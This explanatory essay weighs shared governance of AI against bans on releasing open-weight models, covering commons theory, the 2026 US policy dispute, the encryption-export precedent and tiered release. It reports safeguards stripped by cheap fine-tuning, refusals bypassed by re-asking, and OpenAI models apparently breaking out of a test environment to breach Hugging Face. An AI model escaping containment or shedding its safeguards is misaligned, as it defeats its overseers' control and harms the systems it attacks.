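# Shared Governance of AI as an Alternative to Banning Release

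## What shared governance of AI means

Shared governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which several parties besides the state make, monitor or enforce the rules for AI models. Those parties can include the companies that build the models, the people who use them, the websites that distribute them, local review committees, industry bodies and independent assessors. Supporters propose it as an alternative to a release ban, which would legally prohibit publishing, hosting or using a class of models. The choice between the two became actively disputed in 2026, but the idea of shared oversight is much older than AI. Biologists, chemical firms, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have all policed themselves in similar ways, with uneven results.

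### Open and closed models

A trained AI model is essentially a set of numbers called weights, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to a user's input. During training, software adjusts the weights until the model produces useful output. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A closed model's weights stay on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and users can only send requests and receive answers.

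Developers have options between keeping a model closed and releasing it fully. They can release weights only to applicants who meet stated conditions (gated access), or publish the weights and keep the training data and code private. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) therefore treat openness as a spectrum in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a paper that eighteen specialists signed after a Carnegie Endowment meeting. They also warn against confusing open models with open-source software. Open-source licences must allow nearly any use, while many open models come with restrictions. More importantly, programmers can read source code to work out what a program will do, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way, so publishing them reveals less than it seems to.

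Publishing a model gives other people the result of expensive training. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, estimates that training a large language model uses up to 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about what 1,000 American households use in a year. A finished model can run on a MacBook Air, although the largest ones need far more computing power. Someone who alters a published model therefore avoids nearly all of the cost of building one.

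A developer cannot take back weights it has released. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch it, suspend the users who abuse it or switch it off. Once people have copied a model's weights, deleting the original leaves the copies working, and the developer cannot see how they are used. Bateman and colleagues call the harms of open-weight release potentially irrevocable and "extremely difficult if not impossible to monitor or restrict" with the technology of 2024.

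The second is that users can remove the safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or fail at harmful tasks. Some safeguards are filters that run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the released file. Others come from training and are stored in the weights, so further training (fine-tuning) can change them. When Meta released Llama 2, other developers soon produced a version called Llama 2 Uncensored. In an example from the Harvard chapter, the original model declined on safety grounds to give a recipe for dangerously spicy mayonnaise, while the altered version supplied one. The same chapter reports that the research group Palisade Research spent around $200 on the training that removed the safeguards from even the largest model it worked on. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that withstand fine-tuning.

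Closed models are not safe by default. Bateman and colleagues point out that a closed model loses most of the advantage of being closed if its developer barely monitors its users. In July 2024, the same group wrote that they knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should not have. They called that judgement tentative, and it is now more than two years old, which is a long time in this field. They also expected some future models to warrant tighter release.

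### Who makes the rules, who monitors, who can punish

According to the same paper, a small number of for-profit companies have made most decisions about releasing highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. Three questions distinguish this way of governing a technology from others.

| | Who makes the rules | Who monitors | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
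| Release ban | The state, which forbids a class of models outright | State agencies | Courts and regulators |
| State regulation | The state, which allows release on conditions | A regulator, often relying on developers' reports | Courts and regulators |
| Company self-restraint | Each developer, for its own models | The developer | The developer, against its users; nobody, against the developer |
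| Shared governance | Several parties, with or without the state | Users, hosting sites, committees, outside assessors | Whoever controls something the violator needs, such as membership, hosting or supplies; sometimes the state behind them |

Real arrangements mix the rows of the table. An industry body with a government supervisor, for example, belongs partly to the second row and partly to the fourth. A ban is the most severe form of state regulation. Even so, shared governance is unusual because it separates jobs that the other three approaches tend to leave to a single party, and because its punishments often consist of withholding something. For example, a website can refuse to host a model but cannot fine anyone.

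*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* argues for a form of shared governance called co-governance, in which people inside and outside government design and carry out policy together, for example through citizen assemblies. The public holds part of the decision-making power between elections as well as during them. The chapter contrasts this with top-down rules such as the Biden administration's 2023 executive order (since revoked), which called for continuing reports on who owned and possessed the weights of certain powerful models. Such an order suits a developer with lawyers and a known list of customers, but works poorly for a hobbyist who publishes an altered model. That is a fair criticism of reporting duties, but a citizen assembly would have just as much trouble reaching the hobbyist.

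### Hardin's tragedy and Ostrom's reply

Much of the theory behind shared governance comes from the study of pastures, fisheries and canals. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin published "The Tragedy of the Commons", an essay about a pasture open to every herder. Suppose ten herders share the pasture, and one more animal earns its owner 100 but does 300 worth of damage to the grazing. Because all ten share the damage equally, the owner bears only 30 of it and comes out 70 ahead, while the group as a whole is 200 worse off. Every herder has the same incentive, so they all add animals and the pasture fails. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all". On this view, the only remedies are to divide the resource into private property or to have an outside authority police it.

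Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, replied that Hardin had described a resource with no rules, while most real commons have them. Over decades, Ostrom and colleagues collected cases of fishers, foresters and farmers who had governed a shared resource themselves, some for centuries. In Nepal, where their records eventually covered 229 irrigation systems, farmer-run systems tended to produce more rice, distribute water more evenly and stay in better repair than government-run ones.

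Laboratory experiments helped to explain why. Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave eight people tokens to divide between a safe investment and a common pool that paid less per token as the total rose. Theory predicted that self-interested players would put 64 tokens into the pool, though the group would earn most at 36. Players who could not talk put in more than 64. When players could talk face to face, they earned much more, although their promises were not binding. When they could fine one another but not talk, they imposed so many fines that net returns fell. Groups that talked and then chose their own system of fines did best, reaching 90 percent of the possible maximum. In a related experiment with Colombian villagers, an outside rule with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection restrained people less than conversation with no rule did. That result is a difficulty for anyone proposing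 a ban without the means to enforce it.

### The eight design principles

Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common and found none, because the rules varied too much from place to place. What the lasting systems did share was eight more general features, which Ostrom called design principles. In an irrigation district they look like this:

1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows which canals belong to the district and which farms may draw from them.
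2. Rules that suit the place, with costs in proportion to benefits: a farm that takes twice the water owes twice the work on repairs.
3. A say for those affected: the farmers who live under the water schedule can change it.
4. Accountable monitoring: whoever checks the sluice gates is a farmer or answers to the farmers.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first theft of water brings a small fine, and repeated theft brings much worse.
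6. Quick, cheap settlement of disputes: two neighbours can get a ruling without hiring lawyers.
7. Recognition from above: the government accepts the farmers' right to make their own rules.
8. Nesting: each side canal has its own group, and the groups run the main canal together.

The farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, is one of the longest-running examples of the seventh principle. Thousands of small farmers there share water through ten self-governing irrigation communities. The region's elected Water Tribunal settles disputes orally and swiftly, according to TheWaterChannel's *Irrigators tribunals of the Spanish Mediterranean coast*. It oversees water distribution and hears disputes among irrigators and between irrigators and outsiders, according to Cultural Valencia's *Water Court. UNESCO World Heritage Site*. The court is widely believed to date from at least the tenth century,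 according to the United Nations food agency, FAO, and it has been an official part of the Spanish legal system since 1978. By the Tribunal de las Aguas' own account, neither the centralizing Bourbon monarchy nor the reforming parliament of 1812 reduced its jurisdiction.

The eight principles have held up fairly well. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies in 2009, and two-thirds of them confirmed that robust systems show most of the principles while failed ones do not. The other third did not confirm this, and later research on Spanish irrigation found that even some of the classic cases did not always meet every principle. The principles describe common patterns, and a community that meets all eight may still fail.

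The eighth principle connects to the wider idea of polycentric governance, in which several centres of authority overlap and none controls the whole. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the concept in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where dozens of separate agencies supplied water and other services. Reformers thought this chaotic and wanted to merge the agencies. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and colleagues compared police forces and found no case in which a large centralised department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But they also found that metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few producers ran services such as crime laboratories and radio communications. Specialised technical work, unlike patrols, gained from concentration, and testing an AI model for dangerous abilities looks much more like crime laboratory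 work.

### Applying the principles to AI

The fullest attempt to apply this theory to AI is a classification in Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The earlier *From Firms to Computation* (2025) treated the eight principles as ways of changing the pressures on competing groups so that they benefit from cooperating. Garrido-Merchán's classification is a grid with the eight principles as columns and five layers of AI resources as rows: data, computing power, models, evaluation (with its benchmarks, documentation and shared software) and energy. Each of the forty cells stands for the question of whether some community performs a principle's function for a given resource.

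Many of the cells have existing examples. Data cooperatives pool their members' personal data and return the proceeds to them, much as a credit union does with savings. The European Union's EuroHPC programme pools public supercomputers, with national centres operating under a common body. A group of hospitals can train a model together while each keeps its patients' records and shares only the resulting updates. An open scientific collaboration trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, on a public supercomputer in France and released it under a licence with conditions on use. Garrido-Merchán groups the examples into ten recurring types and argues that those covering a single layer are fragile. On this account, open weights alone do not amount to a commons, because a company that publishes a model but keeps the data and computing power gives outsiders a product but no say in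 how the next one is made.

Garrido-Merchán also rates how developed each cell is, based on personal judgement rather than measurement. In these ratings, energy is the least developed row and graduated sanctions the least developed column. For example, if one of the hospitals sends in corrupted updates, the others must either tolerate it or expel it, because they have no milder sanction.

The grid rests on the claim that use or neglect can wear down all five layers, as they can a pasture. This is plainly true of computing power and electricity. It holds less directly for data and benchmarks, since copying a dataset does not use it up, but somebody must do the work of checking and maintaining it. The claim fits published weights worst, because a neglected file of weights works as well as it did on the day of its release, for good purposes and bad.

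### Where the analogy breaks

Ostrom's farmers depend on the water they share and suffer if they take too much, so each has a reason to want rules and to watch the neighbours. A more serious difficulty is that a person who uses an AI model to defraud strangers or make sexual images of a classmate harms people who never joined any community of users, and loses nothing when the model's reputation suffers.

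Stern (2011) identified this problem in *Design principles for global commons*, well before the present debate. Stern argued that local commons were governable partly because the harm from overuse stayed within the community of users, and because the resource recovered, so people could learn from mistakes. Global resources mostly lack both features. Stern then considered whether the eight principles could apply to global resources and technological risks, and found that clear boundaries did not transfer, rules suited to local conditions possibly did, and the other six did with changes. The largest change concerns monitoring. Farmers can monitor one another because they are also the victims of overuse, but when users and victims are different people, the monitors must be independent of the users and answer to everyone affected. Stern also warns that local self-rule can become counterproductive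 when a group can shift the harm onto others.

The risk also grows with the number of people who hold a dangerous model. Overgrazing takes many herders, and a canal survives if one farmer in a thousand steals water. But *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (Angle Journal, 2015) says of engineered disease that "only one group needs to synthesise such a virus to seed a global pandemic." If 10,000 people held a model that could do damage on that scale, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of using it that way, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent. A community in which 99.99 percent of members behave would be a great success by Ostrom's standards, but it would still probably end in disaster. A few violations matter less for more common abuses such as fraud or fake images, because each case prevented still reduces the total harm.

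Garrido-Merchán names five ways an AI commons can fail: false claims of openness, dependence on a few owners of computing power, free riding (benefiting without contributing), the conflict between scale and sustainability, and the burden of running the institutions. All five threaten the commons or its members. The list omits misuse against outsiders, which is what people who want a ban are worried about.

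So a scheme of shared governance can satisfy most of Ostrom's principles and still leave the main objection unanswered. Four further questions address it more directly: who is bound by the rules, who checks compliance, what happens to violators, and whether anyone can undo the harm. A rule that covers only those who sign up misses the person most likely to do harm, unless that person needs something the signatories control. Developers know the most about their models but also have the most to lose from bad news, which is why Stern wanted monitors who are independent of the users. Expulsion has little effect on someone who already has the model file. Valencia's tribunal can order a farmer to pay for flooding a neighbour's field, because the neighbour knows whose water it was and the field will dry out. But the victim of an altered model often cannot find out who ran it, and no court can recall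 the copies.

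## What a ban on release can and cannot do

Supporters of a release ban want to stop people from making copies so that no one has to recall them later. How well this works depends on whom the law can reach, what those people can get instead, and the kind of ban, since the word covers at least three different proposals.

### Three kinds of ban

A foreign-model ban would stop American companies from using or hosting open-weight models made abroad, in practice those from China. The models would stay on the internet, and the ban would change only who is allowed to run them. Some members of Congress want a weaker version that covers the government's own purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two such proposals. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced in October 2026, would forbid federal agencies to buy or use AI models from "foreign entities of concern",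 or software built on those models. A section of the Senate's proposed defence bill would put similar limits on the Pentagon and extend them to models derived from the restricted ones. Neither proposal was law when Zhou wrote.

A threshold ban would forbid the release of any model whose dangerous abilities exceed some limit, wherever it came from. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay opposing such rules, describes repeated bipartisan bills in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. According to the essay, the bills would make it a crime to upload or even download any other open model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls banning open models a terrible idea but wants to ban any model, open or closed, that fails a mandatory safety assessment.

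A development ban would stop companies from building certain systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, and it has not become law. According to a November 2026 article in Reason magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. A development ban addresses the harm a model can do while its developer is still testing it, which release rules miss. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models. Whether anyone publishes the weights hardly matters to a development ban, so the argument over open models has mostly concerned the other two kinds.

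### The dispute of 2026

American officials had considered limits on Chinese models before. In 2025 the Commerce Department weighed putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. The White House also considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked both ideas, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding the Chinese developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms to the list, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

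The first hard restriction of the summer applied to an American company. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A government can therefore withdraw a closed model from everyone almost at once, but it has no comparable power over published weights.

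A week later Nathan Lambert and Kevin Xu, two writers on AI, warned in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) that open models might be next. They argued that open source supports education, innovation and competition, and that open models were the only counterweight to a "duopoly" of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also argued that restricting open models because of China would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones, and that funding American alternatives would be a better response. Their evidence on economic value and security comes mostly from open-source software, which people can read and repair in ways they cannot with model weights. Their argument about China is stronger because it does not depend on comparing models to software.

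In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones and cheaper to use. Administration officials accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, that is, by training it on the outputs of another model, Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for such large-scale theft. The same officials defended open-weight models in general, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In effect, they treated how a company makes a model as a separate issue from whether it publishes the model.

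Industry replied on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir and the Linux Foundation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter, though Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organising it. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's posting of the letter (2026), but Anthropic had not.

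The signatories conceded that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They did not mention China. Many of them also had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips when more models are in use, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their revenue from models only they can supply. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the two companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

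Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on Anthropic's website three days after the letter. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that such a ban would not address either of two main fears: authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, and misuse of powerful models for cyber or biological attacks. Amodei proposed three measures instead:

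- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling
- crack down on industrial-scale distillation
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed

The third measure is mandatory testing, but Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer may not release it, the measure amounts to a threshold ban, and Amodei and MacCarthy want much the same thing. If failing has no consequence, the test only gives people warning of a danger they are about to face.

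By late November officials had still not restricted the Chinese models themselves. The administration's voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release did not cover open models. The Treasury and the White House were discussing a milder measure that would require companies to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report. A ban on foreign models would probably affect the same companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor built one of their models on a version of Kimi. In October the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese.

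### The case for prohibition

The argument for a threshold ban starts from the fact that release is permanent, which matters more when a model's safeguards are weak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely slowed its tests of recent open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the safety nonprofit SaferAI.

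Opponents of a ban could once reasonably argue that the models could not do much harm, but that is no longer true of hacking. In August 2025 the AI Frontiers essay maintained that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the research group's findings, reported an experiment with GLM-5.3. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before the repaired browser reaches users, and the model turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. For biology, there is better evidence that models refuse too few harmful requests than that they have made real attacks easier.

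MacCarthy disputes the objection that a ban could not be enforced. People who want a prohibited model must get its weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on rented servers from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. Some people would still find copies, but the model would move to the dark web, where ordinary companies and users rarely go. MacCarthy compares this with laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which governments keep even though some people break them. The essay contains no data on how many misusers a ban would stop.

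The comparison with abuse images is better than the one with guns, because both images and weights are files that people can copy for free. It supports the modest claim that the law can keep material off mainstream sites, even if it can't eliminate it. Hosting is also concentrated enough to make this practical. A ban would be easiest to enforce on Hugging Face, which more than 18 million people use to share over 3 million models (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The newspaper also reported that Nvidia, a leading opponent of prohibition, was buying the site for $13 billion.

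Cloud providers may be an even better point of control for a while. The largest open models need far more computing power than a laptop has, so most people who want to run one must rent that power. This advantage fades as smaller models improve. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. A rule for cloud companies could therefore keep a given level of ability from misusers for perhaps a year, after which they could run a similar model at home.

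A ban also works much better before a model is published than after, because there are no copies to track down yet. But it binds only developers within the government's reach, and many of the best open models come from China. MacCarthy accepts this and proposes cooperating with Beijing on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, using access to the American market as leverage. Amodei also thinks that testing must be global to be effective and that China may have its own reasons to agree.

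### Who stops, and who goes elsewhere

Amodei objects to a ban on foreign models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". A ban that made Airbnb stop using Kimi would not stop a criminal from using it for break-ins. This argument rests on common sense rather than a count of misusers, but it is convincing against rules that apply only to companies. It is weaker against rules for hosting sites and cloud providers, because those also affect people who don't intend to obey the law.

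Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restriction could make matters worse. If people cannot get open models through ordinary channels and have no supervised alternative, they will turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, hiding activity that could otherwise have been audited.

Gomes supports this displacement argument with figures, but none of them comes from a ban on models. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This proves that people evade technology controls, but it does not show what share of the trade got through or how much more would have flowed without the controls. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.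 Those employees were mostly breaking an office rule to get their work done. They may well behave differently when the penalty is prosecution, and we can learn little about criminals from small office offences.

The argument also assumes that someone is monitoring the use of open models now. A company running one through an American cloud provider may leave useful records, but a person running one on a home computer leaves none, so a ban cannot make that person harder to monitor. Displacement is a serious worry mainly for the cloud users, who include most of the legitimate users and probably few of the dangerous ones.

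Some legitimate users have good reasons to hide their use of AI. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes working with the Human Rights Foundation to train dissidents and reformers to use AI. People planning a protest under an authoritarian government cannot safely send their plans to a company that keeps records and answers official requests. Many also lack a credit card that an American company will accept. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough for what activists need, so some of the benefit is still to come. Still, a ban that removed models from ordinary websites would probably deter a cautious activist more than a professional criminal.

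A ban on releasing open models can also hurt defenders. After the July breach, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with closed commercial models, which refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models they could run themselves. One incident is not enough to show whether open models help defenders more than attackers, and developers of closed models could make exceptions for verified defenders. But banning open models before arranging those exceptions would leave some victims worse off.

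### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If a government keeps dangerous models closed, it gains the time until somebody publishes an equally capable open one. Researchers estimate this lag by finding an earlier closed model that scored about the same as the best open model and counting the months between their releases.

Epoch AI found that the lag in general ability averaged four months between January and May 2026. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, Lambert estimated in the newsletter Interconnects that the lag had shrunk to roughly three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. Kimi K3 ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, behind Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max. A ban that covered only American developers would not have applied to Kimi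 K3.

The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and got about as far in the long attack as one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag at six to seven months. The two groups use different tests, and their figures together do not show a clear trend.

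All of these numbers depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to questions they have already seen. The lag in real attacks could therefore be longer than the headline figures. Cost, however, favors open models. A full run of AISI's long attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although that model did not get as far.

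AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Distillation shortens this time, so even people who have no objection to open models have a reason to limit distillation. Zhou reports that Anthropic said in October its new defences had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent. Nobody has yet measured whether this has lengthened the lag.

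### A worked example

Suppose a new model would let misusers carry out 100 extra computer break-ins a month if its developer published the weights. The government forbids publication. Some misusers find a substitute at once, such as a foreign model of equal ability, and carry on as before. The rest must wait until somebody beyond the government's reach publishes an equivalent. The number of break-ins that the ban prevents is then

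100 × (share of misusers with no substitute) × (months of delay).

| Share of misusers who find a substitute | Break-ins prevented, 4-month delay | Break-ins prevented, 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 80 | 240 |
| 50 percent | 200 | 600 |
| 20 percent | 320 | 960 |

Because the two factors multiply, a ban that does badly on either one achieves little. If American companies must stop using a Chinese model that is already public, nearly every misuser still has it, and the benefit is close to zero however strictly the companies comply. If only American developers must withhold their models while an equally good Chinese model is open, the ban causes no delay. An agreement that included China would improve both factors, so it would achieve much more than a stricter American law.

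The table leaves out the repairs that defenders make during the delay. If they use a four-month delay to fix weaknesses that would have accounted for a quarter of later break-ins, they prevent up to 25 break-ins a month afterwards, or up to 300 over the following year, including break-ins by misusers who have substitutes. That is far more than the 80 that the ban prevents directly in the top row. The gain would be smaller if defenders would have made some of the same repairs without the delay.

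Partial enforcement can also reduce the risk of a catastrophe somewhat, even though a single misuser is enough to cause one. In the earlier example, 10,000 people each had a one-in-10,000 chance of using a model to cause a disaster, which gave a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. That chance would fall only to 55 percent if a ban left 8,000 of them with a substitute, but to 18 percent if it left 2,000. These reductions last only as long as the ban keeps equivalent models from the rest of the group.

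### The precedent of cryptography

The United States has tried to control the export of easily copied files before. Until 1996, American law classified strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a State Department licence. Companies could usually export only weakened versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke one in three and a half hours with a network of university computers.

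In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. US export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published its source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the program legally.

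The controls also faced a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and sued in 1995 over the requirement to get a licence first. A federal district court agreed that source code was protected speech, and a panel of appeal judges upheld Bernstein's position in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that ruling to hear the case again, but the government loosened its rules before the court could decide. From January 2000, companies could export most retail encryption products of any strength after a single review, and people who published source code openly generally only had to notify the government.

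By then foreign competition had weakened the case for the controls. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls had not stopped determined people from getting PGP, but they had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption among everyone else, because companies shipped weakened versions of popular products such as the Netscape browser. This was a success for intelligence agencies that wanted to read ordinary traffic. The controls also left a security weakness that long outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak keys of the 1990s.

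Model weights resemble encryption software in that people can copy both almost for free, foreign developers supply alternatives, and controls weigh most heavily on companies that obey the law. But one programmer could write the encryption program PGP from published mathematics, while training a frontier model takes enormous computing power. The hardware this requires gives governments something physical to control, which is the basis of Amodei's first measure. In November 2026 the Trump administration moved in that direction with rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips, as reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

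The free-speech argument is also harder to make for weights. It was central to Bernstein's case that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Encryption hid criminals' messages from the police, whereas models can write attack software for criminals, so a government that gives up controls on models may be accepting a larger risk than it did with encryption in 2000.

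Strong encryption stays strong for many years, so the copies of PGP that left the country in 1991 largely defeated US export controls from then on. An open AI model falls behind the frontier within months, so holding back the next model can still be useful after one has escaped control. But the older model keeps every dangerous ability it had at release, and it becomes less of a threat only if defenders fix the weaknesses it can attack.

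## Deciding who gets a model, and sharing control of it

There are many options between publishing a model and banning it. A developer can choose who gets the model, how much of it they get and in what order, or share those choices with other parties. Almost all of these options depend on keeping the weights from leaking.

### Staged release and gated access

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people, watches what they do with it, and then widens access. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for today's open models. A developer that starts with beta testers or approved users can still improve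 the safeguards or change its mind before it publishes the weights.

The weakness is that the earlier steps may reveal little about the last one, which is the only irreversible step. Someone who plans to misuse a model has no reason to do so under observation when the weights will be public in a few months.

Gated access still restricts a model to approved applicants, who either use it on the developer's servers or download the weights. Downloading is much riskier. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them on a public forum.

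A developer can also split a model, running some of its layers on the user's device and the rest on a server. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hide to prevent this.

### Letting defenders go first

A developer can also choose users by what they protect. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic reasoned that similar models would soon reach less careful people, so defenders should start repairs at once.

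By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company said the slow part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. It expected many other developers to have equally capable models within six to twelve months. That head start helps only defenders who get access to the model and can keep up with the repairs.

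Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. After the June expansion, only about 200 organisations had access, or one in a thousand if the total is 200,000. The others could still benefit when a partner repaired software they used, but they couldn't use the model on their own code.

### A scheme of tiers

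Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, want to replace case-by-case choices with a common standard. They propose that developers should have to show that a model is safe enough for a given degree of openness. They set no numbered tiers or thresholds, but their proposal implies roughly four levels:

- Anyone may download a low-risk model.
- Only verified researchers may download a model that exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers in this way.
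- A wider group may experiment with a risky model in a sandbox, a closed environment that never gives them the weights.
- Nobody may release a model for which no safe form of release exists.

The last level is a threshold ban, so the scheme is an alternative to prohibition only for the models below it.

The evidence would come from testing a model against specific threats, such as an attack on a power grid. The developer would then present a safety case, which combines a precise claim that the model is safe enough, the test results, and an argument connecting the two. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to set the thresholds and test methods with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The institutes could have standing panels of experts, or work with security agencies that hold classified information about threats. Governments would enforce the results.

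A model could move to a more open tier when its safeguards improved or when society became better able to withstand its misuse. It could never move back from full release, so the judges would need to be more certain about that step than about any other, but the scheme sets no standard for that certainty. The institutes also have different mandates. In 2025 Britain's concentrated on the most advanced models, while Singapore's focused more on particular applications. If they set different thresholds, a developer could publish from the most lenient country and reach users everywhere.

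Without a common threshold, developers tend to compare a new model with those already available. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company concluded the model was not substantially more dangerous than existing ones. This was more testing than most developers report, but the standard shifts with every release. If each new model may be 10 percent more dangerous than the last, the tenth new model could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original without any developer breaking the rule.

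### The case of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. It would help with hacking, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of defenders through Project Glasswing.

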